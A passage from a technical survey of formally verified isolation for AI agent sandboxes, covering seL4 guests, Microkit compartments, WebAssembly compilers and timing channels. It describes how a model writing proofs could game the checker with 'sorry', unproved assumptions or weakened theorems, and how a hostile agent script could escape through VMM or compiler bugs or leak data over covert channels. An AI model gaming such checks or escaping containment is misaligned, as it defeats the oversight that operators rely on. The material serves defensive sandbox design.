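| VeriSMo | Verus | About 2 | 6 minutes on 32 cores |
| Atmosphere | Verus | 3.3 | Under 20 seconds on a laptop |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that verifying Atmosphere, a microkernel with 6,000 lines of executable Rust, took 1.5 person-years. The case studies in *Verus* (2024) total 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code, a ratio of about 5 to 1. *Verus* also reports checking code 3 to 61 times faster than earlier tools.

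These ratios are only a rough guide to the savings. The figures for Hyperkernel and Serval are low because they count only specifications and invariants, as there is no proof text. The CertiKOS figure includes proofs about concurrency, which neither Hyperkernel nor Serval handles. Most of the Rust code was also easier to verify than existing code would be, since most Verus projects start from scratch and write code to suit the proof (Gordon et al., 2025). Verifying KVM as it stands would probably require a much higher ratio.

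Solvers save human effort more than computer time. Isabelle checks the Nitro Isolation Engine proof in half an hour, which is comparable to the 45 minutes that Hyperkernel's solver-based verification takes on a single core.

### Proofs written by language models

Much of the remaining human effort goes into writing invariants and proof scripts, and a language model can write those too. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a method for verifying Rust code in the Linux kernel, including Binder, Android's system for communication between processes. The company's tools translate the code into Lean, AI provers write proofs where they can, and every proof must pass Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs.

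A proof that passes this check can be relied on without trusting the model that found it. For example, if a model proposed the invariant "every entry before *i* is free" for `lowest_free`, the solver would reject it. A proof checked by Lean's kernel doesn't require trusting a solver either.

This holds only if the model can't change what the checker is checking. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof, with a warning, and Verus lets a developer assume a fact without proving it. A model could also weaken the theorem or edit the code. The team therefore has to freeze the code and the theorem in advance, reject any new assumptions, and confirm that the final proof applies to those exact files. A Lean file can also run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, so a model-written proof needs a sandbox like any other model-written program.

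The checker can't detect when a theorem isn't the one people wanted. If a model writes both `dup` and its specification and omits the reference count from both, the proof succeeds because the two match, but the kernel can still discard a file that a program is using. Someone has to notice the requirement missing from the specification. The translation needs review for the same reason. Where Runtime Verification's tools don't support a Rust feature, its engineers write replacement code and use compile-time assertions to link it to the original. A proof about the replacement is useful only if it behaves the same way as the original code.

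Good tools can reduce how much people have to read. NiStar's information-flow policy is 26 lines, while the invariants and relations Nickel needs for the proof take about 700. A mistake in those 700 lines can make the proof fail but can't make an insecure kernel pass, so a language model could write them without human review. Reviewers could then focus on the policy and on whether the model of the system includes every action a program can take. They would still need a separate specification of what the kernel should do, because a kernel that refused every request would also satisfy noninterference.

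This approach suits changes to a kernel that already has a proof, such as seL4's single-use reply capabilities, which were slow to re-verify. Most of the theorems already exist, so if a model repaired the broken proofs, people would mainly need to review the specification changes.

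## Running Linux for an agent in a virtual machine on seL4

An agent's scripts need a shell, compilers and a package manager, and seL4 has none of these. Porting them would be a huge job, so it is more practical to run Linux as a guest, with seL4 as the hypervisor. The operator can then keep passwords and other sensitive data in separate programs outside the virtual machine.

### The path of a guest fault

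On Arm, seL4 runs at EL2, the guest's Linux kernel at EL1 and the agent's scripts at EL0. A script's system calls go to the guest kernel, and most of them never involve seL4.

seL4 itself supplies only a few mechanisms for virtual machines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Virtualisation*. An object called a vCPU holds the guest's privileged registers, which seL4 saves and restores when it switches between guests. Second-stage page tables are ordinary kernel objects, so a program needs capabilities to fill them in. seL4 forwards the guest's exceptions to a VMM, which does everything else. The VMM is a user-mode program, and each guest has its own.

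When a script saves a file, the guest kernel writes it to the virtual disk. The disk follows virtio, a standard for shared-memory queues that Firecracker also uses.

1. The guest kernel puts a request in the queue and writes to the disk's notification register, say at guest address 0xA000050.
2. The second-stage table has no entry for that address, so the processor traps into seL4.
3. seL4 saves the guest's registers and sends the VMM a message describing the fault.
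4. The VMM works out which device the address belongs to, reads the request from the queue and passes it to the component that manages the real disk.
5. The VMM replies to the message, and seL4 resumes the guest at the next instruction.
6. When the disk has finished, the VMM puts the result in the queue and asks seL4 to inject a virtual interrupt, which prompts the guest kernel to collect it.

### What a compromised VMM can reach

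A script that takes over the guest kernel can put anything in the queue. If the VMM has a bug in the code that reads requests, the script may take over the VMM too. It then has the VMM's capabilities, which cover the guest's vCPU and memory and a few channels to other components.

An attacker who takes over a guest's VMM gains complete control of that guest, which it already largely controlled. It still can't map another guest's pages, because the VMM has no capabilities to them. Firecracker also runs one process per virtual machine, but an attacker who takes over that process can go on to attack the host's Linux kernel. On seL4, the attacker would next have to attack the seL4 kernel, which is about 10,000 lines of mostly verified code.

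This argument depends on the kernel's virtualisation code being correct, which it wasn't in the unverified Intel configuration before version 16.0.0.

A compromised VMM can also send malformed requests over its channels, so the components at the other end must treat every VMM as hostile.

### CAmkES, Microkit and LionsOS

CAmkES, the older framework for building systems on seL4, assembles a system from components and includes a VMM for Linux guests. *Lions OS* (Heiser, 2024) criticises CAmkES as rigid and says its overheads swamp the kernel's performance. The CAmkES virtualisation library supported 64-bit guests on Arm but only 32-bit guests on Intel, according to a copy published by Open Secura.

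Its replacement is Microkit. A developer lists the system's programs, memory regions and channels in an XML file, and a tool turns the file into a bootable image. Each program runs in a protection domain, which has its own address space and one thread. The seL4 Foundation's *Microkit User Manual (v2.3.0)* states that a protection domain can manage at most one virtual machine, to keep guests apart.

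libvmm is a library for writing VMMs on Microkit. It runs on AArch64 and x86-64, and on x86 it can boot Windows as well as Linux. In the library's README, Trustworthy Systems describes it as still in development and not ready for production use. The latest release, version 0.2.0, dates from August 2026.

A Microkit system can have at most 63 protection domains, and the developer must declare them all in advance. Since every guest needs its own VMM, one machine can host fewer than 63 guests. A service can't create a new virtual machine for each agent session, but a parent protection domain can restart a VMM, which could then load a fresh guest. The parent would have to clear the old guest's memory first, because a compromised VMM might not do it.

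LionsOS adds drivers, file systems and networking to Microkit. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues designed it for embedded systems such as cars and aircraft, and say in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) that they don't yet aim to support cloud servers.

### Sharing a disk or network card

An operator can assign a physical device to one guest, but several guests usually have to share a network card. LionsOS uses small components for this. A driver operates the card and offers a standard interface to it, and components called virtualisers share the card among clients, which can be VMMs or native programs.

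Incoming packets are the difficult case because the card puts each one into any free buffer before any software knows which client it is for. The receive virtualiser reads the packet's header and chooses the client. A copier then copies the packet into memory that only this client can read. The designer can omit the copier and let every client read the whole receive area. This avoids a copy but lets each guest read the others' traffic, so it would be a poor choice for guests that belong to different customers.

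The virtualisers and copiers are part of the TCB. If a virtualiser assigns a packet to the wrong client, one customer's data reaches another customer even though the kernel meets its specification. But these components are short. In a point-of-sale terminal that Heiser and colleagues built, the receive virtualiser has 160 lines of code, the transmit virtualiser 122 and the copier 79. The 16,280-line network protocol library runs inside each client, so it can't break isolation.

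Heiser expects verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. According to the 2026 seL4 Summit abstracts, proofs already exist for some network drivers, including one that the company Galois verified for a deployed system.

For devices without a native driver, LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver in a small virtual machine of its own. A program in that virtual machine passes requests between the Linux driver and the LionsOS queues. After trimming, a driver virtual machine for a disk needs only 12 MiB of memory. The one for graphics provides only a display, so an agent couldn't use it to run computations on a graphics processor.

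An IOMMU has to stop the device from reaching memory outside the driver's virtual machine, and the kernel proofs don't cover this. IOMMU support also varies by chip. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Status* lists Intel's IOMMU as supported but the generic driver for Arm's as still under development.

### Measured overheads

*Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) compares the CAmkES VMM with three other hypervisors on a four-core Arm board. It reports an overhead below 1% for hypervisors of this kind when they use large memory pages and no other guest is competing.

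Competition for the shared cache and memory adds much more overhead. Cache colouring, which gives each guest its own part of the cache, prevents the use of large pages and can slow a guest by up to 20%. Even with colouring, the overhead reached 60% when another guest used memory heavily. The colouring figures come from the other hypervisors, because seL4's version of colouring wasn't public at the time.

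The guests in these tests had no disk or network card, so the results provide little information about installing packages. The CAmkES VMM runs as a single thread on one core, so a guest with several virtual processors could have to wait for it during heavy disk or network use.

Heiser and colleagues measured networking with native programs instead of guests. On one Arm core at 1 GHz, LionsOS received and returned a full gigabit per second with about a third of the core idle. Linux used the whole core to reach about half that rate. An agent's guest would be slower than the native programs because its packets pass through Linux's network code and the VMM as well as LionsOS.

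In another test, more relevant to sandboxes, they inserted a component that simply forwarded packets, and it added almost no overhead. Putting a network filter in its own compartment should therefore add little overhead beyond that of the filtering itself.

### Which guests run on a verified kernel

Of the verified configurations that include hypervisor mode, only single-core AArch64 has the integrity and confidentiality proofs.

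Microkit always uses the MCS kernel instead of that AArch64 configuration. The seL4 Foundation expects the proof of the MCS kernel's C code on AArch64 in 2027, so a libvmm guest on Arm runs on a kernel whose C code doesn't yet have a complete proof. Proofcraft completed the MCS proof for RISC-V in June 2026, but seL4's support for virtual machines on RISC-V is experimental. An operator who wants the verified AArch64 kernel today has to use the older CAmkES VMM or write a new one.

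On x86-64, the architecture of many servers, seL4's virtualisation code is unverified. seL4 doesn't support AMD's virtualisation hardware, and Microkit allows a guest on Intel hardware only one virtual processor.

Even with seL4's proofs for Arm, moving to Arm servers is difficult because developers must specify the memory layout when they compile seL4 for Arm, while Arm servers report their layout at boot. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Schwyn, of the company Neutrality, proposed a new boot process to solve this. Most of the Arm machines that Microkit supports are small development boards, such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

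### An agent in four compartments

Suppose an operator wants an agent to edit a repository and open pull requests without ever holding the key that authorises them. The system could have four compartments:

- The Linux guest, with its VMM, runs the agent's harness and scripts.
- The tool broker receives requests such as "open a pull request", checks them against the operator's policy and carries them out.
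- The credential store holds the key and signs requests for the broker.
- The network filter forwards traffic to permitted servers.

In Microkit, the path from the guest to the broker might look like this, with the details of the virtual machine left out:

```xml
<memory_region name="requests" size="0x1000" />

<protection_domain name="vmm" priority="100">
    <program_image path="vmm.elf" />
    <map mr="requests" vaddr="0x4000000" perms="rw" />
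    <virtual_machine name="agent"> ... </virtual_machine>
</protection_domain>

<protection_domain name="broker" priority="150">
    <program_image path="broker.elf" />
    <map mr="requests" vaddr="0x4000000" perms="r" />
</protection_domain>

<channel>
    <end pd="vmm" id="1" />
    <end pd="broker" id="1" />
</channel>
```

The VMM writes requests into a page that the broker can only read. A second page, with the permissions reversed, would carry the replies. The broker has to copy each request before checking it, as Sandlock's supervisor does. The file gives the VMM no access to the credential store's memory and no channel to the store, so the VMM starts without those capabilities.

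The table assumes the verified AArch64 kernel, with each compartment in its own scheduler domain. For every arrow, the kernel theorems show that a third compartment can't read or change the data being passed, apart from leaks through timing. The theorems don't cover what the two ends send each other.

| Arrow | What must hold | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Guest ↔ credential store (no channel) | Neither can directly reach the other's data | Kernel theorem |
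| Network filter ↔ credential store (no channel) | Neither can directly reach the other's data | Kernel theorem |
| Guest → broker | The broker refuses requests outside the policy | Nothing |
| Broker → guest | Replies contain no secrets | Nothing |
| Broker → credential store | The store signs only the kinds of request it should | Nothing |
| Credential store → broker | The store releases signatures and never the key | Nothing |
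| Guest → network filter | Traffic goes only to permitted servers | Nothing |
| Broker → network filter | Signed requests go only to the right server | Nothing |
| Network filter → guest and broker | Each receives only its own replies | Nothing |
| Network filter ↔ network card | The driver operates the card correctly | Component proof, for some drivers |

Component proofs could fill most of the gaps. The credential store is a good place to start because it can be very small and its most important property is simple. The store's output must depend on the key only through the signatures. The broker would need a proof that it enforces the operator's policy, which somebody would have to write down precisely.

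Even with all these proofs, a script that controls both the guest and the VMM could open any pull request the policy allows and send the repository's contents to any permitted server. Only a stricter policy would prevent this.

If the operator builds the system with Microkit today, the two "Kernel theorem" rows depend on the unfinished MCS proofs. On an Intel server, these rows depend on unverified virtualisation code.

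### Existing systems with guests on seL4

The best-known examples are two aircraft from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small drone and a Boeing helicopter around seL4 and put untrusted software in a Linux guest. Security testers who had full control of the drone's guest could crash the guest but couldn't disrupt the flight.

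Other projects use a guest to keep old software running. DornerWorks is writing a VMM for satellites so that engineers can start with all their existing flight software in a virtual machine and move it to native components one program at a time. In an earlier project, RapiLog, Trustworthy Systems ran an unmodified database in a Linux guest. A virtual disk outside the guest held log data safely in memory and wrote it to the real disk later, which raised the database's throughput by up to 100%.

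Nobody appears to have published an agent sandbox built on seL4. The sandboxes that Prasakis cites in October 2026 use other isolation layers, and no talk at that year's seL4 Summit describes an agent sandbox built on seL4. The closest project is Carrels, a research system from UNSW that creates, moves and destroys isolated containers on a running LionsOS system. Its developers built it for microservices, small server programs that usually run in native containers but can run in a virtual machine instead. An agent that uses ordinary Linux tools would need the virtual machine.

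## WebAssembly: isolation enforced by the compiler

The layers described so far rely on the processor to stop a program that reaches outside its memory. WebAssembly (Wasm) leaves most of this work to a compiler. Developers compile a program to Wasm, a portable bytecode for an imaginary machine. A runtime such as Wasmtime then translates the bytecode into instructions for the real processor and adds the checks that keep the program inside its own memory. The general technique is called software fault isolation.

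Entering a WebAssembly sandbox doesn't require switching privilege modes or page tables. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) puts the overhead at little more than that of a function call. Cloud services can therefore run different customers' modules in one process, as *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2024) points out. But a single mistranslated instruction could then expose all of those customers' data.

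### What a module can do

A Wasm module consists of functions, global variables, tables of functions and usually one linear memory, a block of bytes whose length is a multiple of 64 KiB. The program's data goes in the linear memory, while its machine code and return addresses stay outside. A buffer overflow in a C program compiled to Wasm can still corrupt the program's data, but it can't overwrite a return address.

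The runtime validates a module before running it. Every function has a declared type. Instructions take their operands from a stack, and the validator can work out the type of each value on it without running the code. A branch can go only to the start or end of a block that encloses it, so no instruction can jump into the middle of another function. A program can choose a function from a table while it runs, but the runtime checks that the function has the expected type before calling it.

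Wasm has no system calls. To open a file, a module has to call an imported function, and the host decides which functions to supply. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions. A module without imports can compute, but it can't reach a file or a network.

### From a load to a machine address

This instruction, from VanHattum and colleagues, multiplies *x* by 8 by shifting it left three bits, then reads four bytes at the resulting address:

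```
(i32.load (i32.shl (local.get x) (i32.const 3)))
```

The validator confirms that the shift receives two 32-bit integers and that the load receives one. It can't confirm that the address is in bounds, because *x* isn't known yet, so the compiled code has to ensure that.

The compiler pads the 32-bit address with zeros to 64 bits, an operation written `zext`, and adds the place where the linear memory starts in the host process:

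```
machine address = base + zext(x << 3)
```

A 32-bit number is less than 2^32, so the result is always less than 4 GiB above `base`. According to *WaVe*, by Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, runtimes usually reserve 8 GiB of addresses, with the linear memory in the first half and a guard region in the second. The page tables forbid any access to the guard region. If a four-byte load starts at the last byte of memory, it extends into the guard region, the processor faults, and the runtime stops the module. The compiled load therefore needs no bounds comparison.

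Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, once got this calculation wrong. An x86-64 load can shift part of its address by up to three bits, so Cranelift saved an instruction by moving the shift into the load. But the processor performs that shift on the padded 64-bit number, so the compiled code calculated `base + (zext(x) << 3)`.

| *x* | Correct distance from `base` | Distance in Cranelift's code |
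|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 bytes | 16 bytes |
| 0x60000001 | 8 bytes | 12 GiB + 8 bytes |

32-bit arithmetic discards the top bits of the second number, but 64-bit arithmetic keeps them, which puts the address 4 GiB past the end of the guard region. A test with small values of *x* would have missed this bug, but VanHattum and colleagues report that a malicious module could use it to read and write memory 6 to 34 GB away.

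Guard regions of this kind can't protect the 64-bit memories that newer versions of Wasm allow, because no reservation could cover every possible address. The compiled code has to compare each address with the size of the memory instead. For a four-byte load from a memory of at least four bytes, it can trap if `addr > size - 4`. Testing `addr + 4 > size` is unsafe because the sum can wrap round. If `addr` is 2^64 − 2, the sum is 2 and the load doesn't trap.

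### Proofs about the language

Wasm's official standard includes a formal definition of the language, which is unusual for a language that industry created. Conrad Watt translated a 2017 draft into Isabelle/HOL, and the work for *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* exposed several errors before the standard was final. Watt, Rao and colleagues, in *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, updated this to the published standard as WasmCert-Isabelle and wrote a second version, WasmCert-Coq. Both contain proofs of two theorems:

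- **Preservation:** if a well-typed state takes a step, the next state is well typed and promises the same type of result.
- **Progress:** a well-typed state has either finished, possibly with a trap, or can take another step.

By induction, a validated module never reaches a state for which the standard defines no behaviour, such as an addition with an empty stack. Under the standard, the load above either returns bytes from the linear memory or traps.

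WasmCert-Isabelle also provides a verified interpreter, which passes the roughly 17,810 tests in the official suite. The interpreter relies on unverified code to decode the binary format and do arithmetic. WasmCert-Coq defines both the decoding and the arithmetic, but Watt and colleagues had not yet proved that its code for setting up a module was correct.

A proof that WebAssembly is sound does not guarantee that a runtime implements it correctly. Watt had already proved the language sound when Cranelift's developers introduced the shift bug. The theorem remained true, but it did not cover the code Cranelift produced, because the bug made that code deviate from the language Watt had proved sound.

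The proofs do help with testing. Wasmtime's developers use fuzzing, which runs random modules on both Wasmtime and an interpreter and compares the results. The official reference interpreter was poorly suited to this because its running time could grow with the square of the length of a program's execution. *WasmRef-Isabelle* (Trela, 2024) describes a faster interpreter and a proof that it refines a simpler one, which in turn follows the standard. The proof covers only runs that finish without the interpreter crashing. Trela reports that the slowest fuzzing test took less than a second, compared with 48 seconds for the reference interpreter. The Wasmtime team adopted the new interpreter for its automated tests.

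### Compilers built to confine

Bosamiya and colleagues wrote vWasm, a compiler from Wasm to x86-64, in the proof language F*. Its theorem, slightly simplified, is:

```
for every input program the compiler accepts and every n,
if the output code starts in a safe state,
it is still in a safe state after n steps
```

A state is safe if no instruction so far has accessed memory outside the module's allotment or done anything else invalid. The compiler's input can be malicious, and its output doesn't have to compute the right answer. This meant the compiler's front end needed no verification, which made the proof smaller. Random testing found more than 15 mistakes in the results of compiled programs, none of which threatened confinement.

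Where possible, vWasm confines an address with a mask instead of a trap. With a 64 KiB memory, the compiled code computes `base + (addr & 0xFFFF)`, so address 0x12345 becomes 0x2345. A faulty program may then corrupt its own data and continue, which departs from the WebAssembly standard but doesn't affect the host. The mask would be useless if a program could jump to the instruction after it. The proof therefore groups each check with the access it protects, and shows that a program can enter a group only at its start and leave only at its end.

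The work took about two person-years. On 30 numerical programs, code compiled by vWasm ran on average 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than code from the other compilers. Turning off the sandboxing changed the running time by 0.2%, so nearly all of the slowdown came from missing optimisations. The TCB includes F*, the solver Z3, the model of x86-64 and the assembler.

The same team's rWasm took one person-month to develop. It translates Wasm into Rust code without `unsafe` blocks and relies on the Rust compiler to enforce isolation. The compiled code was on average 3–26% slower than three of the four fastest runtimes in the comparison. Bosamiya and colleagues describe rWasm as provably safe, but their argument is informal, and the whole Rust compiler is in the TCB. Compilation is also slow, averaging 137 seconds for the benchmarks, compared with 16 for vWasm.

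### Verifying Cranelift's rules

Neither compiler replaced Cranelift, which has too many optimisations for anyone to redesign it easily around a proof. Cranelift chooses machine instructions with a large set of rules, each of which gives a pattern to look for and its replacement. VanHattum and colleagues built Crocus to check these rules one at a time with an SMT solver. For the faulty shift, the solver's task is:

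```
find values of base and x for which
base + zext(x << 3) differs from base + (zext(x) << 3)
```

One answer is *x* = 0x20000000, for which the first address is `base` and the second is 4 GiB higher. Crocus reproduced this bug and others that the developers had already fixed, and it found two new ones. It verified the rules for Wasm 1.0's integer operations on AArch64, but it couldn't fully handle memory operations because it didn't model instructions that change the machine's state.

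Its successor, Arrival, added memory and floating-point operations. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arrival proved 10,807 paths through the rules correct and could check 97.8% of the paths in scope within 11 minutes. Arrival derives 93% of its descriptions of machine instructions from Arm's own specification, so fewer are written by hand.

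Arrival also found a bug in rules that Crocus had wrongly verified. Dividing −128 by −1 gives 128, which doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit integer, so the compiled code should trap. The code tested for −128 by subtracting 1 and checking for overflow, but it used 32-bit arithmetic, in which −129 doesn't overflow. The bug couldn't affect Wasm modules, since Wasm has no integer type narrower than 32 bits, but other users of Cranelift might have been exposed to it.

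These proofs add nothing to a program's running time. However, Arrival's evaluation covers only AArch64, one of four processor families that *CLIR* (2026) lists as supported by Cranelift. The evaluation also leaves out the earlier optimisations and the later step that assigns values to registers. *TrustMee* (2026) notes that a separate checker tests the register assignments under continuous fuzzing.

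### Checking the compiled code

A runtime can avoid trusting the compiler by inspecting the machine code before running it. Google's Native Client (NaCl), which ran native programs in Chrome before Wasm existed, did this with a small checker, and RockSalt later provided a formally verified one. Both depended on a special compiler that arranged its output to make checking easy. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) applies automated proof to the same problem.

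*VeriWasm* instead checks the output of an ordinary Wasm compiler, Lucet. Like translation validation, it examines one compiled program at a time, but it establishes only that the code stays in its sandbox, not that it behaves the same as the source. The check runs before the program starts, so it doesn't slow the program down.

For the load, the checker must establish that the upper 32 bits of the address were zero before the addition. A 2021 bug in Cranelift, which both Lucet and Wasmtime used, could fill those bits with copies of the number's sign bit. The 32-bit address 0x80000000 then became −2 GiB, so the load went 2 GiB below `base` instead of 2 GiB above it. VeriWasm missed the bug, which Bosamiya and colleagues attribute to a specification that handled signed numbers incorrectly.

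### The functions a module imports

When a module calls an imported function, the function runs as ordinary host code, with access to the whole process and the host's files. To delete a directory for a module, for example, the host function has to check that the name lies inside the module's memory, follow any symbolic links, confirm that the result is inside the module's root directory, and pass that path to the operating system. Johnson and colleagues found that the runtime Wasmer performed the checks but then passed on the original path, so a module could delete directories outside its root. Eight other functions in Wasmer followed the same procedure correctly.

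WaVe, the runtime they wrote, implements WASI's 45 functions in Rust. The verifier Prusti proves three policies for every sequence of calls a module might make:

- Host functions read and write only the module's own linear memory on its behalf.
- The module reaches only files under its root directory.
- Its network connections use permitted protocols and go only to addresses on the host's list.

Each system call has a short specification of its effects, such as writing a number of bytes to a buffer or opening a path. The verifier must show that every effect satisfies the policies. For paths, the runtime first replaces all symbolic links and then counts directory levels from the root. The path `data/../../secret.txt` goes to level 1, back to 0 and then to −1, so WaVe refuses it.

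WaVe has 4,646 lines of verified runtime code and 1,357 trusted lines, including the 43-line policy and 567 lines describing system calls. The trusted computing base also includes Prusti and the operating system. In a small benchmark of five calls, WaVe took on average 2.16 times as long as a direct system call, compared with 2.43 times for Wasmtime. WaVe also spent less time on these calls than Wasmtime in all seven larger applications tested.

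WaVe's proof assumes that each sandbox has one thread and exclusive access to its root directory. A coding agent often works in a folder that an editor or another agent is also using. If one of them replaced a directory with a symbolic link after WaVe checked a path but before the system call ran, the call could reach a location WaVe hadn't checked. For the proof to apply, the operator has to give the agent its own copy of the folder.

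### Wasmtime's security advisories

The Wasmtime project published four security advisories in 2025, mostly about host crashes and a memory leak. These affect availability, which none of the proofs above covers. It published 12 more on 9 April 2026, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). The team had found 11 of them in three weeks by searching the code with language models. The table sorts those 11. Winch is Wasmtime's newer compiler, which operators have to select explicitly. Components are modules that exchange values such as strings through a standard interface.

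| Location of the flaw | Number | Proof that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the language | 0 | Type soundness |
| Cranelift | 2 | Arrival, for the flaw on AArch64; its proof doesn't cover the one on x86-64 |
| Winch | 4 | A proof of the compiler, which Winch lacks |
| Values passed between components | 4 | A proof like WaVe's for out-of-bounds accesses, but not for crashes |
| Memory reused by another module | 1 | A proof that the runtime clears old data |

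Two of the flaws, one in Winch and one in Cranelift on AArch64, were critical because they could let a module escape. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-34971*, the Cranelift flaw meant that compiled code could check one address and then load from another. This affected only 64-bit memories, and only if the operator had turned off Wasmtime's default protection against speculative-execution attacks, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the version most common in production.

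The Cranelift flaw was in the part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified. Cranelift's developers had changed the rules in Wasmtime 32.0.0 without updating the formal model to match. When the team updated the formal model, the verifier reported the same bug that the language models had found. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to run the verification on every change to these rules. It also acknowledges that neither compiler had continuous fuzzing on AArch64, although it doesn't know whether fuzzing would have found the flaws there.

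Guard pages can make compiler mistakes less serious. In January 2026, Wasmtime fixed a Cranelift bug on x86-64 that could make a module load data from outside its sandbox. NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64* explains that this could happen only with guard pages disabled. Even then, the module couldn't access the data without a second bug.

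### What an agent can run

Agents mostly write Python and shell commands, not Wasm. A harness can compile a Python interpreter to Wasm once and then pass it each new script as data, which makes a slow compiler such as rWasm more practical. The interpreter doesn't need to be trusted. A script that exploits a bug in it gains control of the module's memory and imports, which the runtime already treats as hostile.

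Python packages with parts written in C need a version compiled for Wasm, because a build for Linux on x86-64 contains native instructions. Bosamiya and colleagues also exclude programs that use threads or `longjmp`, a C function for jumping out of nested calls. Later extensions to Wasm remove some of these limits, but the proofs by Watt and colleagues cover only version 1.0, and WaVe assumes a single thread. WASI has no function for starting another program, so an agent would need a Linux sandbox to run an ordinary shell script that calls a compiler and then a test suite.

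Speed varies with the task. In an image-conversion test, Bosamiya and colleagues measured slowdowns of 30% with rWasm and 280% with vWasm relative to native code. *TrustMee* reports that a component that does cryptographic work took 3.67 times as long under Wasmtime as it did natively.

Wasm suits short calculations and data processing better than work on a whole repository. In 2024, for example, NVIDIA described running model-written Python in the user's browser with Pyodide, a build of the Python interpreter for Wasm. In 2025, Hugging Face added a similar option to smolagents, its library for building agents, which runs Pyodide in the JavaScript runtime Deno. Chrome and Deno use Google's V8 engine to compile Wasm, and none of the proofs in this section covers V8.

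Pyodide also lets Python code call JavaScript functions, so a script may be able to do anything the surrounding JavaScript can. The operator has to restrict the JavaScript environment as well. Putting the whole runtime in a restricted process or a microVM adds protection, because a module that escapes through a compiler bug still has to get past that outer layer.

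## Timing channels and what is proved against them

A noninterference proof compares what a program can observe in two runs. In the kernel and hypervisor proofs described so far, those observations don't include time. A kernel can therefore satisfy its theorem while one program learns another's secrets by measuring how fast its own code runs.

The usual cause is a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Reading from it takes a few processor cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. Suppose programs S and T take turns on one core. They share no memory, and the policy forbids T from sending anything to S, but their data compete for the same place in the cache. S reads one of its own variables, which leaves a copy in the cache. T then has its turn, and S reads the variable again:

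| Secret bit that T holds | What T does | Value S reads | Speed of S's read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 5 | Fast |
| 1 | Reads its own data, which displaces S's copy | 5 | Slow |

S reads 5 in both cases, so the output is the same and the theorem holds. If the model's output included how long the read took, the two runs would differ and the proof would fail. Other processor state can leak in the same way, including the TLB, the branch predictors (which guess which way a branch will go), and the prefetchers (which load data before a program asks for it).

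Taking the clock away from S would help in principle, but *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes this as infeasible except in extremely constrained settings.

### Covert channels and side channels

The leak is a covert channel if T reveals the bit on purpose, and a side channel if T reveals it unintentionally through its normal work, in which case S is the attacker.

If a sandbox contains confidential records, a hostile script inside it may act as T and signal them to a partner outside. If the script has no secrets of its own, it may act as S and try to learn a neighbour's. Covert channels are a harder test for an isolation layer than accidental leaks, because a defence that stops a cooperating sender also stops the same mechanism from leaking by accident.

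Closing timing channels is worthwhile only if the model-generated code has no easier way to send data out. Ge and colleagues regard covert channels as impossible to prevent in a public cloud, where virtual machines can communicate with the outside world anyway, so in that setting they aim only to stop side channels.

Spectre attacks blur this distinction. A processor often guesses the outcome of a branch and executes instructions based on that guess. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can exploit this to make fragments of a non-malicious program act as the sender.

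### Partition, flush and pad

Ge and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4. It assigns programs to security domains and prevents each domain from affecting the timing of the others.

The kernel partitions the larger caches, which lie outside the core. A page's physical address determines which part of such a cache can hold it. The kernel can therefore sort pages into groups, called colours, that never compete for space, and give each domain different colours. The number of colours is

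```
cache size / (associativity × page size)
```

where the associativity is the number of places in the cache that can hold a given address. The Arm chip in the experiments has a 1 MiB cache with an associativity of 16, so 4 KiB pages give it 16 colours. The Intel chip's innermost data cache, at 32 KiB with an associativity of 8, has only one and can't be partitioned this way.

Cache colouring must cover the kernel's own code as well as user memory. When only user memory was coloured, one program could tell which system calls another had made from the traces they left in the cache. This channel leaked 395 bits per second. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each domain its own copy of the kernel.

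The kernel can't colour state inside the core, so it flushes that state to a fixed condition at every domain switch. The flush takes longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data, because the processor must first write the changes back to memory. To hide this difference, the kernel pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time after the timer interrupt before it starts the next domain. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains, since T could otherwise set a timer to interrupt S's turn.

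Flushing can't separate domains that use a core at the same time. So hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one core, must be off unless both threads belong to the same domain. Stopping covert channels also requires running only one domain on the whole machine at a time, because domains on different cores can signal to each other through the memory bus.

### Measured leakage and cost

Ge and colleagues measured how much information a receiver gained from each signal, in thousandths of a bit. The numbers in parentheses are the highest readings that noise alone would plausibly produce:

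| Channel | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |
| Time away from the core | 8.3 | 0.6 (0.6) | 1,400 | 210 (237.2) |

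The L2 channel on the Intel chip stayed open. At one signal every 2 milliseconds, it could carry about 25 bits per second, which would leak a 256-bit key in about ten seconds. Ge and colleagues suspect that the data prefetcher causes the leak. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4, which is still above that test's noise limit of 4.1.

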